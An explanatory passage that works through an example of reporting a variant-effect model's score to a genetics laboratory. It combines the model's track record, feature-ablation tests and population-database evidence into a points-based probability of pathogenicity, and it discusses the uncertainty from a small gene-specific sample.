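| Track record | Laboratories have resolved 1,000 missense variants with scores from 0.90 to 0.95, and 800 were pathogenic. Half of the whole test collection was pathogenic, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In this gene, they have resolved only 12 such variants, of which 7 were pathogenic. |
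| Explanation | The model responded to a change in a coiled coil. Switching off that feature lowers the score to 0.20, and switching off fifty others, one at a time, barely changes it. Nobody has tested whether the variant breaks the coil. |
| Case evidence | The variant is absent from large population databases. There is no laboratory assay, family study or second patient. |

The laboratory can use this report without guessing which evidence supports which claim. The score gets 1 point as supporting evidence for its ratio of 4, the variant's absence from the databases adds another, and the explanation adds none. With 2 points and a prior of 10%, the variant has a 32% probability of being pathogenic and remains of uncertain significance.

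The laboratory should be cautious even about that figure, because the track record for this gene is 7 out of 12, or 58%, well below the 80% for all genes. With so few variants, though, the true share could be between about 32% and 81%. A report that gave only the overall figure would leave out both the lower share and the uncertainty.

The explanation can still change what the laboratory does. If the tests had shown that the score depended on the edge of the DNA window, the laboratory would have good reason to discard it. Discarding the score would leave 1 point and a probability of 19%.

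The last part of the report is most worth adding to. If the woman's brother had both the variant and the disease, and her two healthy older sisters didn't have the variant, this family evidence would add 2 points, raising the probability from 32% to 68%. A new version of the model would need a new score, track record and explanation, but the family evidence would still count.
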